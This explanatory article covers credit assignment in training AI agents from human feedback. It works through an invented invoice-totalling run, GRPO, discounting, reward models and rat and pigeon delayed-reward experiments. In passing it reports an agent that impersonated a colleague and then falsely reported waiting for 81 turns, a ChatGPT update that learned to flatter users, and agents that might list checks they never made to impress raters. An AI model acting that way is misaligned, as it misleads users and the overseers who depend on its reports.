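# Which step a human judgment refers to in long agent trajectories

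## The problem of one judgment for many steps

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by using tools. It takes an action, such as searching the web, reading or editing a file, running code or sending a message, and then uses the result to choose its next action. A step is one action together with the reasoning that led to it. A trajectory, or run, is the full record of an agent's work on one task. Raters are the people who judge these runs. Some are paid to do so, and others are users who disliked what the agent did. Developers train new versions of the model on their judgments.

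A judgment usually covers a whole run or comes after it ends, but the mistake behind it happened at a particular step. To learn from the judgment, a developer has to decide how much each step contributed to the result, a problem researchers call credit assignment. Human raters complicate this because the step that annoyed them may not be the one that caused the failure.

### How long runs are

Most requests to an agent are short, and a minority are very long. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) logged how 43 developers used two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, between September 2025 and June 2026. Half of all requests took two tool calls or fewer. The mean was 10.8, and the top one percent took at least 113. Sessions, which can include many requests from one user, averaged 101 tool calls. These numbers come from a research group's own daily work, so other users may well differ.

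Tasks that researchers build to train or test agents tend to run longer. In *Interlock* (2026), which generates long tasks for training, the median run had 40 tool calls. The survey *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026) lists the UltraHorizon benchmark, whose runs average more than 400. Run times vary just as widely. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code typically works for about 45 seconds before it stops, but by early January 2026 the longest 0.1% of stretches lasted over 45 minutes, nearly double the figure three months earlier.

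Failures cause some of this length. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty. In its main example, a run with 98 agent actions, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. A rater who opened the record at the end would have to scroll back through those turns to find where the agent renamed its account.

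### Forms of human judgment

A rating at the end, such as a thumbs up or down, is the least specific form of judgment. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of people using coding agents, observes that users seldom give ratings, and that when they do, it tends to be after the interaction is over rather than when they first felt pleased or annoyed. The rating may reflect a surface impression, an accidental click, or a bug that the user found later. It is also unclear how much of the work the rating covers, because a conversation with an agent can go on indefinitely and nothing marks where the rated part begins.

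In a comparison, the rater picks the better of two runs. *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) describes a system in which two agents carry out the same task at the same time. The judge, who does not know which agent is which, sees replays of both runs and both final results, then picks one, declares a tie, rejects both or abstains. If each run has 40 steps, that single verdict covers 80 steps. Some platforms also collect a reason. In *DSArena* (2026), where users compare two complete data analyses, the options include "More accurate", "Better charts" and "Faster". The reason narrows down which quality mattered, but "More accurate" could still refer to any step that involved the numbers.

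Users who approve or reject actions as the agent works come closer to judging a single step. By default, Claude Code needs the user's approval for each action, and the user can also interrupt it. Anthropic found that newer users switched off all approvals in roughly 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. The timing of an interruption is a good clue to which step it refers to, but an interruption is not always a complaint. In 32% of cases the user was supplying missing context or a correction, in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to go on alone. Approvals are limited because the user gives them before the action has had any consequences.

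A step label judges one named step, so its target is clear, but labeling steps takes expert time. For *AgentProcessBench* (2026), two experts independently labeled the steps of every run and agreed on 89.1% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.767. The experts agreed less on tasks with a lot of interaction and tool use, which are also the tasks where a whole-run rating is hardest to interpret.

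Users also complain in words, in the next message. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, found that developers pushed back with corrections, rejections or failure reports in 45.7% of turns, in a collection of almost 18,000 coding sessions. General chat seems to yield much less. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations of which only 3.89% contained any feedback, some of it as thin as the word "wrong". (The two percentages count different things, turns in one case and conversations in the other.)

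A complaint about a single reply can leave little doubt about the fault, as when a user writes "I said YES or NO only", an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026). After a long run, it is less clear which step the user means. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) simulates users of coding agents from recorded sessions, and its message classifier has to identify whether a person is pushing back on the agent's last turn "or earlier". In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wen and colleagues attach each reaction to everything the agent did since the user's previous message. They present this as a working assumption and don't claim that those steps alone caused the reaction. Session records can also mislead because some input messages don't come from people. *TraceDance* (2026) reports that people wrote only 74.8% of the input messages in its Claude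 Code sessions, and software generated the rest.

### How judgments train a model

Training from human feedback treats the model as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action based on what the agent has seen so far. A reward is a number that expresses how good a piece of behavior was. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts many tasks, each attempt receives a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-reward behavior more likely and low-reward behavior less likely. This takes more attempts than people can score, so developers often train a second model, the reward model, on a limited set of human judgments to predict what a person would prefer, then use it to score the rest. A single score for a whole run, based on its result, is called an outcome reward.

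*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, traces the use of one judgment for a whole output to the InstructGPT model of 2022 and its successors, when raters judged single responses of about 500 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). This approximation is crude but works for shorter outputs. Agent runs now span 10 to more than 100 turns, and some common training rules still apply one score to every token in the run. In Zhang's example, a wrong tool call at turn 3 then receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) also treats matching feedback to actions as a distinct challenge.

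Companies already train on their users' reactions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter and placate users, and it suspected that the new signal had contributed. The company wrote that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong", but even when that is true, the rating does not show which step went wrong.

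*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, describes how the company turns users' responses to its coding agent, Composer, into rewards and releases an improved version as often as every five hours. The team expects longer tasks to make feedback rarer but "crisper", because the user will be judging a complete outcome and not a single edit. That seems right about the outcome, but longer tasks make it harder to tell which steps a judgment refers to, since each judgment covers more of them. In a later announcement, Cursor called credit assignment "an increasingly difficult challenge" as runs grow to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

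### A 40-step run with one thumbs down

Suppose a user asks an agent to total a company's invoices for March. At step 6 the agent misreads the dates, which the suppliers write with the day first. It reads 05/03 as 3 May instead of 5 March and leaves that invoice out. It also reads 03/04 as 4 March instead of 3 April and counts that invoice. At step 22 the agent deletes a file and immediately restores it, which looks alarming but does no harm. At step 37 it skips a comparison with the company's ledger that would have caught the error. At step 40 it confidently reports the wrong total, and the user clicks thumbs down.

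The example is invented, but the early error is realistic. In 95 failed runs, Wang, Wen and colleagues placed the original fault at a median of 18% of the way through, and step 6 of 40 comes at 15%. (A language model did the annotation, following a written protocol, so the figure deserves some caution.)

The same thumbs down could refer to different steps, depending on what the user saw and expected. A user who knows roughly what March cost and read only the final report is reacting to step 40. They may have no earlier step in mind, because they consider how the total went wrong to be the agent's concern. An accountant who opens the log and traces the missing invoices could mean step 6. Someone who watched the run live and saw the file disappear may have decided on a thumbs down at step 22, eighteen steps before clicking, perhaps without ever learning that the total was wrong. A manager who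 expects every figure to agree with the ledger could object to step 37, because they would excuse a misread date but not an unchecked total.

These objections call for different corrections, and each correction leaves something else as it was.

| If the user meant | The agent should learn to | What stays uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Step 6, the misread dates | establish the date format before sorting invoices by month | the habit of skipping checks |
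| Step 22, the deleted file | ask before deleting, or work on a copy | the wrong total |
| Step 37, the skipped check | compare the total with the ledger before reporting | the misreading, though the agent could now catch it |
| Step 40, the confident report | state which checks it has not made | the wrong total, now with a warning |

### Intended, decisive and credited steps

When a user gives one judgment on a long trajectory, three kinds of step are easy to confuse. The intended step, of which there may be several, is the one the user was reacting to. The decisive step is the one that caused the result, meaning that correcting it would have turned the failed run into a success. The credited steps are those that the training rule makes more or less likely because of the judgment.

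The intended, decisive and credited steps each require different evidence. One can find the intended step by asking the user, provided the user had a step in mind and remembers it. To find the decisive step, one can correct the date format in step 6, let the agent continue from there, and check whether the total comes out right. The result doesn't depend on the user's opinion. The credited steps follow from the training rule alone, even if the intended and decisive steps are unknown.

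In the invoice run, the intended, decisive and credited steps can all differ. If the user clicked because of the deletion, the intended step is step 22. The decisive step is step 6, although step 37 could also qualify because the check could have saved the total too, and researchers' definitions settle such ties differently. Under a rule that applies one score to the whole run, the credited steps are all 40, including 36 that nobody objects to. Training can still work, because sound steps also occur in successful runs, and the credit they receive there can offset the blame. But this takes many runs, and it fails for any harmless habit that happens to occur mostly in bad ones.

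Training should not always target the decisive step either. A user who clicks because of the deleted file has a reasonable complaint, since the next restore might fail, and a developer who attributes that click to step 6 fixes the total but ignores the complaint. Another user might click the same button but care only about the total, and blame the deletion for it, thinking that some invoices went missing with the file. This user is wrong about the cause, and a developer who follows the complaint doesn't fix the total.

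The step that gets blamed may not be the one that caused the result. In this case, 34 steps separate the misread dates from the click, and a rater or a training rule may blame whatever happened last. A rater may also blame a vanishing file over a quiet misreading because the file is more salient, meaning that it draws more attention regardless of its effect on the result. And a user who knows the outcome can see step 6 as an obvious blunder, even though they might have read the dates the same way with only the information the agent had at that point.

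## How training rules spread a judgment over steps

After the thumbs down at step 40 of the invoice run, a training rule gives each of the 40 steps a number called its credit. Positive credit makes a step more likely in similar situations, and negative credit makes it less likely. Training rules differ in how they turn one judgment into 40 numbers.

### The same credit for every step

Many developers train agents with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a rule that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for math problems. The agent attempts the same task several times, each attempt gets a score, and the rule compares each run with the rest of its group:

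credit = (the run's score − the group's mean score) / the group's standard deviation

Researchers calculate a run's advantage using the standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary. Every token in the run gets the same advantage.

A user normally rates only one run, so the other scores have to come from a reward model or an automatic check. Suppose the agent does the invoice task eight times, and six runs score 1 and two score 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each failed run gets a credit of (0 − 0.75) / 0.433, or −1.73. The run with the misread dates is one of the two failures, so all 40 of its steps get −1.73, while every step of a successful run gets +0.58.

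The credit for the same failure depends on how the other runs went. If only two of the eight had succeeded, the failure would get −0.58. If all eight had failed, every credit would be zero, and the developer would learn nothing from the thumbs down. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the credits on tasks where nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. For example, a lone failure among eight gets −2.65. *OR Else* (2026) adds that the quality of the estimate depends on the group's size, how varied the scores are, and the formula for the standard deviation.

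Because every step gets its run's credit, the same step can get positive credit in one run and negative credit in another. If all eight runs begin by opening the invoice folder, that step gets +0.58 six times and −1.73 twice, which adds up to zero. *SALT* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this averaging explicitly. When several runs share a step, with the same recent history, action and result, the step gets the average of its credits. Steps that occur in only one run keep that run's credit. The folder step therefore gets zero credit, but if only one of the eight runs deletes a file and that run fails, the deletion keeps its −1.73.

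Even when each step is scored separately, a step's score can affect the credit given to earlier steps. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO in which a model scores every step, and a step's credit is the sum of the normalized scores from that step to the end. A bad score for the deletion at step 22 then lowers the credit of steps 1 to 22 but does not change the credit of steps 23 to 40. This is partly reasonable, since earlier steps may have led to the deletion, but step 6, where the dates were misread, would also lose credit even though that mistake had nothing to do with the deletion.

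### Credit that fades with distance

An older family of rules gives more credit to steps near the outcome. With discounting, a reward loses a fixed fraction of its value for every step separating it from an action. With eligibility traces, each step leaves a trace that shrinks by a fixed factor at every later step, and a reward credits earlier steps in proportion to their remaining traces. Either way, a step that comes d steps before the outcome has the weight cᵈ, where c is the fraction that remains after each step. Step 6 comes 34 steps before the thumbs down, so its weight is c³⁴.

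| Factor per step (c) | Step 6 | Step 22 | Step 37 | Step 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 1 |

At 0.95, the confident report at step 40 gets almost six times as much blame as the misreading that made it wrong. The deletion gets more than twice as much as the misreading only because it happened later.

In practice, many algorithms apply the fading to surprises, which are changes in the score that a second model, the critic, predicts for the run at each step. A step's credit is its own surprise, plus c times the next one, plus c² times the one after that, and so on. If the critic's estimate stays at 0.8 until the score turns out to be 0 at step 40, that is the only surprise. With c at 0.95, step 40 gets −0.8 and step 6 gets −0.14. If the estimate instead falls from 0.8 to 0.1 when the agent misreads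 the dates at step 6, step 6 gets −0.72 and step 40 only −0.1. So these rules can find an early mistake, provided that the critic has learned to lower its estimate after mistakes of that kind. Even then, earlier steps are also blamed, and step 5 gets −0.68 because it came just before the error.

Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*, say that assigning credit by closeness in time is a heuristic that may be too simple for complex environments. Their example is a person who stays dry in an afternoon shower because they decided that morning to carry an umbrella. They instead measure how much knowing the outcome changes the probability that the agent took a given action. If an agent misreads dates in 50% of all runs but 90% of failed ones, knowing that a run failed makes the misreading 1.8 times as likely, so the misreading gets blame however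 early it came. If the agent deletes a file in 10% of both all runs and failed runs, the ratio is 1 and the deletion gets neither credit nor blame. The method needs a model that predicts these probabilities accurately, and the researchers still prefer standard methods when useful feedback follows soon after an action.

### Reward models that add up the steps

A comparison doesn't produce a score, so it needs a different treatment. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of short video clips of an agent, asked which they preferred, and trained a reward model on the answers. The model gives each step a reward, and the worth of a clip is the sum of its steps' rewards. If R(A) and R(B) are the sums for two clips, the formula for the probability that a person prefers B is

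P(B over A) = exp R(B) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

Researchers still use this model, for instance in *PrefO2O* (2026). The probability that people choose one run over another depends only on the difference between the two runs' sums. Let A be the invoice run and B a run that reports the right total. If R(B) is 3 higher than R(A), the model predicts that people will choose B about 95% of the time.

A single comparison doesn't show which step made the difference. A reward of −3 at step 6 predicts the same choice as −3 at step 22, or as −0.075 at each of the 40 steps. Many comparisons narrow this down, because some runs contain a deletion without a misread date and others contain a misread date without a deletion. If people keep choosing against runs with a deletion, the deletion gets a negative reward. The reward model therefore learns what people choose against, which may not be what made the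 result wrong.

Adding up rewards without discounting also means assuming that people don't care when things happen. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and say discounting would also be reasonable. Their clips lasted one or two seconds, so the assumption could do little harm. It is much riskier for a 40-step run, where a rater may have forgotten step 6 by the end. Other models of the rater make different assumptions. For example, TAMER includes a reaction delay, and in the regret model people judge how far each action falls short of the best one.

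Developers usually don't reward a language model's steps separately. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) explain in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reward model scores the finished response and every token before the last gets a reward of zero. Another rule then has to spread that score over the tokens. They propose dividing it according to the reward model's attention weights, which indicate how much each token contributed to the model's prediction. But those weights describe the reward model, and a human rater may have looked at something else.

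### Random and systematic error

Under equal credit, the praise that a harmless step gets in good runs tends to offset the blame it gets in bad ones, and a formula shows when. Suppose users judge only whether the total is right. The agent restores the deleted file at once, so runs with a deletion succeed as often as runs without one. If the agent deletes a file in a fraction p of its runs, the average push that training gives to this behavior is proportional to

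p × (1 − p) × (average credit of runs with a deletion − average credit of runs without one)

Rad, Filom and colleagues derive this expression for good and bad solutions in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), and the algebra is the same for any choice between two behaviors. When the two averages are equal, the push is zero, so on average the deletion stays as common as it was. The misread dates keep a negative average because runs that contain them nearly always fail.

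The comparison has to be between runs that had reached the same point. An agent may restore files mostly when a task is already going badly, which makes restored files more common in failed runs. On average, this doesn't count against restoring files, because any other action at that point would also have been part of a run that was going badly.

That reasoning fails when something outside the record influenced the choice. Suppose a developer trains on logs of human accountants, who ask about the date format exactly when the paper invoices look ambiguous, and the logs don't show the ambiguity. Every job succeeds. The logs would be the same whether asking rescued the ambiguous jobs and would have been harmless in the others, or was unnecessary in the ambiguous jobs and would have ruined the others. Zhang uses an example of this form to prove that text, actions and results alone may not be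 enough to determine even whether a step helped or hurt, however many runs there are.

Now suppose that users do react to the deletion. They approve 50% of runs without one but only 40% of runs with one, although the totals are right equally often. Collecting more runs doesn't shrink this gap of 10 percentage points, only the random variation around it. With eight runs of each kind, the difference in approval typically varies by about 25 points, enough to hide the gap. With 800 of each, it varies by about 2.5 points, and training reliably pushes the agent away from deletions. That is a good result if users object to the deletions themselves. If they care only about the total and wrongly blame the deletion for it, more data makes training more likely to reinforce their mistake. A step that impresses raters without helping, such as a long list of checks that the agent never made, would become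 more common in the same way.

Rad and colleagues trained a small language model to write Python programs, with eight attempts per problem, and deliberately flipped some of the scores to test random and misleading scoring. Their measure J is the share of correct programs the scoring accepts minus the share of wrong programs it accepts. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the test problems on the first attempt.

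| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

Training still helped when the scores rejected 70% of correct programs, but it almost wiped out the model's ability when they accepted slightly more wrong programs than correct ones. According to the theory, training with any positive J eventually reaches the same result as training with perfect scores, but the experiment was too short to confirm this. The collapse in the last row may also be partly due to answers that exceeded the length limit and automatically scored zero.

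J is an average, so even when it is positive, training can push a particular step in the wrong direction. Raters may accept far more right totals than wrong ones and still mark down every run with a deletion. Training would then improve the totals but also remove the deletions. The usual allowance for human error doesn't help. Christiano and colleagues assume a 10% chance that a person answers a comparison at random. In the example above, this assumption lowers the predicted preference for run B from 95% to 91%, but it can't represent a rater who is wrong in the same direction every time.

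*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves more generally that, without extra assumptions, no learning agent can avoid the effects of a faulty reward, because it has no information about how the reward it observes relates to the true one. Agents can avoid the problem when the data allow enough cross-checking. For the invoice task, a developer could recalculate the totals and check whether users rate runs with a deletion lower even when the total is right.

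Training with correct scores can still leave a useless step in place if the training tasks contain a misleading pattern. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train an agent on 500 factual questions, where web search helps, and 500 math problems, where it doesn't. They attached an irrelevant tag to every factual question. When they later put one such tag on grade-school math problems, the agent searched the web on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% without the tag. Accuracy was about the same, 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without, so scoring the final answer would do little to discourage the searches. More runs on the same tasks probably wouldn't help either, because searching made sense for every tagged question in training.

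### Habits that start by chance

Averaging protects a harmless step only when there are many runs. Suppose an agent has a useless habit of checking the folder's contents a second time. A developer collects eight runs with the habit and eight without it, and every run has a 50% chance of success. The runs with the habit will have at least two more successes than the others about 23% of the time. The number of successes with the habit plus the number of failures without it behaves like the number of heads in 16 coin tosses. A lead of two or more means at least ten heads, which happens in 14,893 of the 65,536 possible sequences.

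Say that five runs with the habit succeed, and three without it. Under GRPO, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success gets +1 and each failure −1. The credits of the runs with the habit add up to +2 and those of the other runs to −2, and the habit becomes more common. (The opposite result is just as likely and would make it rarer.)

The next group of runs comes from the changed policy, which shows the habit more often. The habit doesn't lower the score, so training doesn't push its frequency back toward half. After a few more lucky groups, the agent may show it almost every time and rarely try the alternative. If the agent skips the habit in 1% of runs, only 15% of groups of 16 include even one run without it. At 0.1%, fewer than 2% do. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) shows that a solution can hardly recover once its probability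 falls far below 1/K, where K is the group size. In the paper's toy problem, three answers were equally correct and started out equally likely, but GRPO still settled on one of them at random.

Theorists disagree about how much luck determines which of two correct solutions training favors. Lochab and colleagues calculate that the more common solution gains on the other even on average, because it is sampled more often and so receives more positive credit. In *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026), GRPO preserves the ratio between the two on average, and only chance in sampling shifts it. Equations from Rad and colleagues suggest why the accounts differ. The correct solution that starts out most common comes to dominate under the plain update, but equally good solutions keep their proportions under a variant that penalizes large changes to the policy. A habit can become permanent on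 either account. Both treat each solution as a separate option, but in a real language model, training on other tasks could also strengthen or weaken the habit.

More runs make a lucky start less likely. With 80 runs of each kind, a proportionally equal lead of 20 successes happens about once in a thousand times. Rad and colleagues calculate that the random fluctuations are inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size. Going from eight runs to the 64 that *DeepSeekMath* used per question reduces them by almost two thirds.

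In *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions*, Iskander, Alonso and colleagues (2020) rewarded each player's agent in a team sports game for its teammates' successes, including ones it had done nothing to bring about. This left the agents "susceptible to superstition". The term comes from B. F. Skinner's experiments with pigeons and refers to behavior kept up by a reward that doesn't depend on it. The researchers trained on larger batches of play to prevent this, but did not report how much it helped.

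A baseline is a number that the rule subtracts from the score, such as the group mean in GRPO. Without one, a thumbs up worth 1 reinforces every step of a successful run and a thumbs down worth 0 changes nothing, so the agent tends to repeat whatever it was doing when it first succeeded. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) show in *Beyond variance reduction* that the baseline does not change the average update but can determine whether a policy gets stuck. They simulated a choice between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0, with a baseline of −1, so either action became more likely whenever the agent tried it. Depending on the size of the updates, 5%, 14% or 22% of the simulations settled on the worse action.

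*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) proves that to be sure of reaching the best policy, a learner must react slowly to poor actions it keeps sampling. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that subtracting the expected score can be enough to guarantee this. These results protect against actions that are worse than the alternative, but not against the useless habit. Having the habit is exactly as good as not having it, so a policy that always shows it still counts as a best policy.

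Exploration means the agent keeps trying actions it would otherwise rarely take. Chung and colleagues prove, for simple choice problems, that the policy converges on the best action if every action keeps a large enough chance of being tried. If the agent had to skip the second folder check in 10% of its runs, 81% of groups of 16 runs would include at least one without the check. The developer could then see that the habit is useless, but training on the scores still wouldn't remove it.

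A penalty for each extra step would remove it, and so might a KL penalty, which pulls the policy back toward an earlier version of the model. Rad and colleagues calculate that the KL penalty returns a choice to its original frequency when the scores carry no information about that choice. When the scores are misleading, the policy still moves in the wrong direction, but less far than it would without the KL penalty.

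### Raters' attention

All these formulas start from a judgment that somebody has already made. To predict how a thousand thumbs-down ratings will affect file deletions, a developer needs to know how much a deletion changes the rating when everything else about the run stays the same. Theory can't provide that number or show whether raters give more weight to the last few steps, the most alarming one, or the final total. If they judge mainly by the closing report, even GRPO, which gives equal credit to all 40 steps, will mostly teach the agent to write better closing reports. Discounting would not correct this, because its weights depend only on a step's position and not on what the rater looked at.

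Ratings alone also can't show whether users object to deletions or wrongly blame them for the total. Finding out requires asking the raters or showing them the same run with different information about its outcome.

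## Conditioning experiments on delayed reward

In these experiments, the animal corresponds to the trained agent and the feeder to the rater. The experimenter chooses one response, such as pressing a lever, that will produce food or water after a delay. Reinforcement is the strengthening of behavior by a consequence that follows it, and the experiments measure which of the animal's actions the delayed reward reinforced. Because the experimenter chose the response, we know which step earned the reward, whereas we would have to guess which step earned the thumbs down in the invoice run. But the feeder operates by a fixed rule and doesn't evaluate the animal's behavior, so these experiments provide no direct evidence about what a rater has in mind.

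### Fixed, stacked and resetting delays

If a rat presses a lever and food comes 30 seconds later, the rat may well press again while it waits, so the experimenter has to decide what the extra presses do. With a fixed delay, they do nothing. With stacked delays, each press starts its own 30-second timer and brings its own food. With a resetting delay, each press restarts the 30 seconds. A rat that kept pressing every 4 seconds would get food every 32 seconds with a fixed delay, every 4 seconds after the first 30 with stacked delays, and never with a resetting delay.

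| Type of delay | When the rat gets food | Time from the latest press to the food |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 30 seconds after the first press | 2 seconds |
| Stacked | after 30 seconds, then every 4 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Resetting | only once it stops pressing for 30 seconds | 30 seconds |

A fixed or stacked delay of 30 seconds can therefore work like a delay of 2 seconds. The resetting delay keeps the full gap, but Killeen (1994) points out in *Mathematical Principles of Reinforcement* that it also teaches the animal not to press, because every extra press postpones the food. The experimenter could remove the lever during the delay, but its disappearance would then signal that food is coming, giving the animal an immediate consequence for pressing. Researchers call a delay signaled if a light, tone or other change accompanies it, and unsignaled otherwise.

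*Response acquisition with delayed reinforcement in the presence of an irrelevant operandum* (Williams, 1996) describes an experiment by Wilkenfield and colleagues that compared all three arrangements, with delays of up to 16 seconds, or 32 for the resetting kind. Rats learned to press the lever under all three. With fixed and stacked delays, they learned about as fast as rats that got food immediately, but some learned more slowly with resetting delays of 16 or 32 seconds. This may be because the actual gap between press and food was longer, or because a resetting delay rewards pausing.

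### How far back a reward reaches

A delay-of-reinforcement gradient is a curve showing how a reward's effect shrinks as the time between the response and the reward grows. Johansen, Killeen and Sagvolden (2007), in *Behavioral variability, elimination of responses, and delay-of-reinforcement gradients*, measured it in 16 rats, eight from a hyperactive strain and eight from a related control strain. Each rat faced a wall with 20 holes. A nose poke into one of them produced a drop of water if enough time had passed since the last drop. The researchers lengthened the required interval from 1 second to 300 seconds over the sessions.

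The rats poked various holes in the meantime. For each poke, the researchers noted how long before the next drop it came and whether the rat poked the same hole again at any time in the following interval. They then fitted a formula to the results:

influence = c · exp(−λt) + b

Here t is the number of seconds between the poke and the water, and the influence is the probability that the rat repeats the poke in the next interval. The constant b is that probability when the water comes too late to make a difference, and c is how much an immediate reward raises it above b. The increase fades at rate λ, halving every 0.69/λ seconds.

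The researchers fitted the curve to each rat's data and to each strain's pooled data. The values of c and b below come from the fits to individual rats.

| Strain | c | b | λ, separate fits | λ, pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperactive | 0.506 | 0.111 | 3.89 (halves in 0.18 s) | 0.63 (halves in 1.1 s) |
| Control | 0.528 | 0.119 | 0.95 (halves in 0.73 s) | 0.38 (halves in 1.8 s) |

In the separate fits, a control rat repeats a poke with a probability of 0.65 if the water follows at once, 0.32 if it follows a second later, and 0.13 after four seconds, barely above the floor. For a hyperactive rat, the probability is down to 0.12 after one second. The pooled data give a much slower decline, so the estimate of how long the water can be delayed and still reinforce the poke depends on the analysis.

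The design also makes the gradient look steeper. The poke that produced the water was always in the same hole, and a thirsty rat would return to that hole in any case. When the researchers left out the pokes in the water hole, the gradients were flatter.

### Learning across longer delays

Rats can learn from a reward that comes half a minute late, even though a reach of a few seconds seems to rule this out. Williams recounts experiments from 1990 in which Lattal and Gleeson used unsignaled, resetting delays of 5 to 30 seconds. Their rats and pigeons knew how to eat from the feeder but had not been trained in the response that produced food. They learned it anyway, while animals that had a lever or key but got no food hardly responded.

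With only one lever, a rat might press it more often just because food makes the rat more active. A second lever that produces nothing helps rule this out. Sutphin (1998), in *Response Acquisition with Delayed Reinforcement*, gave groups of eight untrained rats two levers in 8-hour sessions. Pressing one lever produced water after a resetting delay of 8, 16, 32 or 64 seconds. For some rats the other lever did nothing, and for others pressing it during the delay canceled the water.

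At every delay, most rats pressed the productive lever more than control rats, which never got water, pressed either lever. But the rats with a productive lever didn't always prefer it to the other one.

| Delay | Other lever does nothing | Other lever cancels the water |
|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | clear preference for the productive lever | clear preference for the productive lever |
| 16 and 32 seconds | no clear preference | clear preference for the productive lever |
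| 64 seconds | no consistent preference | no consistent preference |

When water was delayed by 16 or 32 seconds, it strengthened lever pressing in general, including presses on a lever that produced nothing. At these delays, the rats told the levers apart only if pressing the wrong one made them lose water.

Keely, Feola and Lattal (2007), in *Contingency Tracking During Unsignaled Delayed Reinforcement*, tested whether rats keep track of which of two levers produces food when the levers' roles are swapped several times. The rats generally pressed the food-producing lever more, but the difference shrank with successive reversals, probably because both levers had by then produced food. In another experiment, the rats tended to press the lever that didn't produce food less when pressing it postponed the food by 30 seconds.

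People can learn across such gaps too, though not everyone does. In *Response acquisition by humans with delayed reinforcement* (Okouchi, 2009), students touched a screen, and a particular sequence of two touches earned points after a delay of up to 30 seconds. The students learned the sequence but produced it less often when the delay was longer. Yoked controls, who received points on the same schedule regardless of what they touched, did not learn it, so learning required the points to depend on the sequence.

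*Origins of altered reinforcement effects in ADHD* (Johansen, Killeen and colleagues, 2009) suggests that people can greatly extend the few seconds over which a reward normally works by putting a rule into words. Its example is a child who remembers that doing homework earned a smile from the teacher.

### Behavior that fills the gap

In their 2009 review, Johansen and colleagues argue that the passage of time itself accounts for little of the harm that delayed reward does to learning. A reward strengthens the state the animal is in when the reward arrives, along with whatever it still remembers doing. After a long delay, a rat that pressed a lever may be sniffing a corner, so the food strengthens sniffing. The number of possible causes also grows with the delay. If an animal does one of two things at each step, there are 2ⁿ possible histories over n steps. For the 34 steps between the misread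 dates and the end of the invoice run, that is about 17 billion.

The same account explains how rats can learn despite the delay. If a rat makes four wrong responses and then the correct one, the food strengthens all five. But over many rewards, only the correct response consistently comes before the food, so it is strengthened the most. Averaging over many trajectories similarly protects harmless steps when a training rule gives every step equal credit.

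There is evidence that the number of intervening events matters more than the time elapsed. The review describes an experiment in which five pigeons saw a rapid series of red and green flashes and had to indicate which color was more common. The latest flashes influenced the answer most, and a flash had almost no influence once about six more had followed. When the researchers lengthened the pause between flashes from 75 to 425 milliseconds, the influence still declined at the same rate per flash. But the experiment tested the birds' memory of what they had seen, and memory of their own actions might work differently.

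Killeen did test memory for actions. Four pigeons pecked a key for grain, and a computer rewarded them for pecking faster in some weeks and slower in others. It judged their speed by a running average of the pauses between pecks:

new average = α × latest pause + (1 − α) × old average

If α is 1, only the latest pause counts, and smaller values give more weight to earlier pauses. Killeen reasoned that the birds would learn fastest when the computer weighted the past as their own memory did. He tried six values between 0.03 and 1. Three birds learned fastest at 0.25 and one at 0.5.

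At 0.25, each peck has 75% of the weight of the one after it, and the last four pecks have 68% of the total weight. This is the discounting rule from the previous section with a factor of 0.75 per step, which would give the misread dates at step 6 less than a ten-thousandth of the blame given to the final report.

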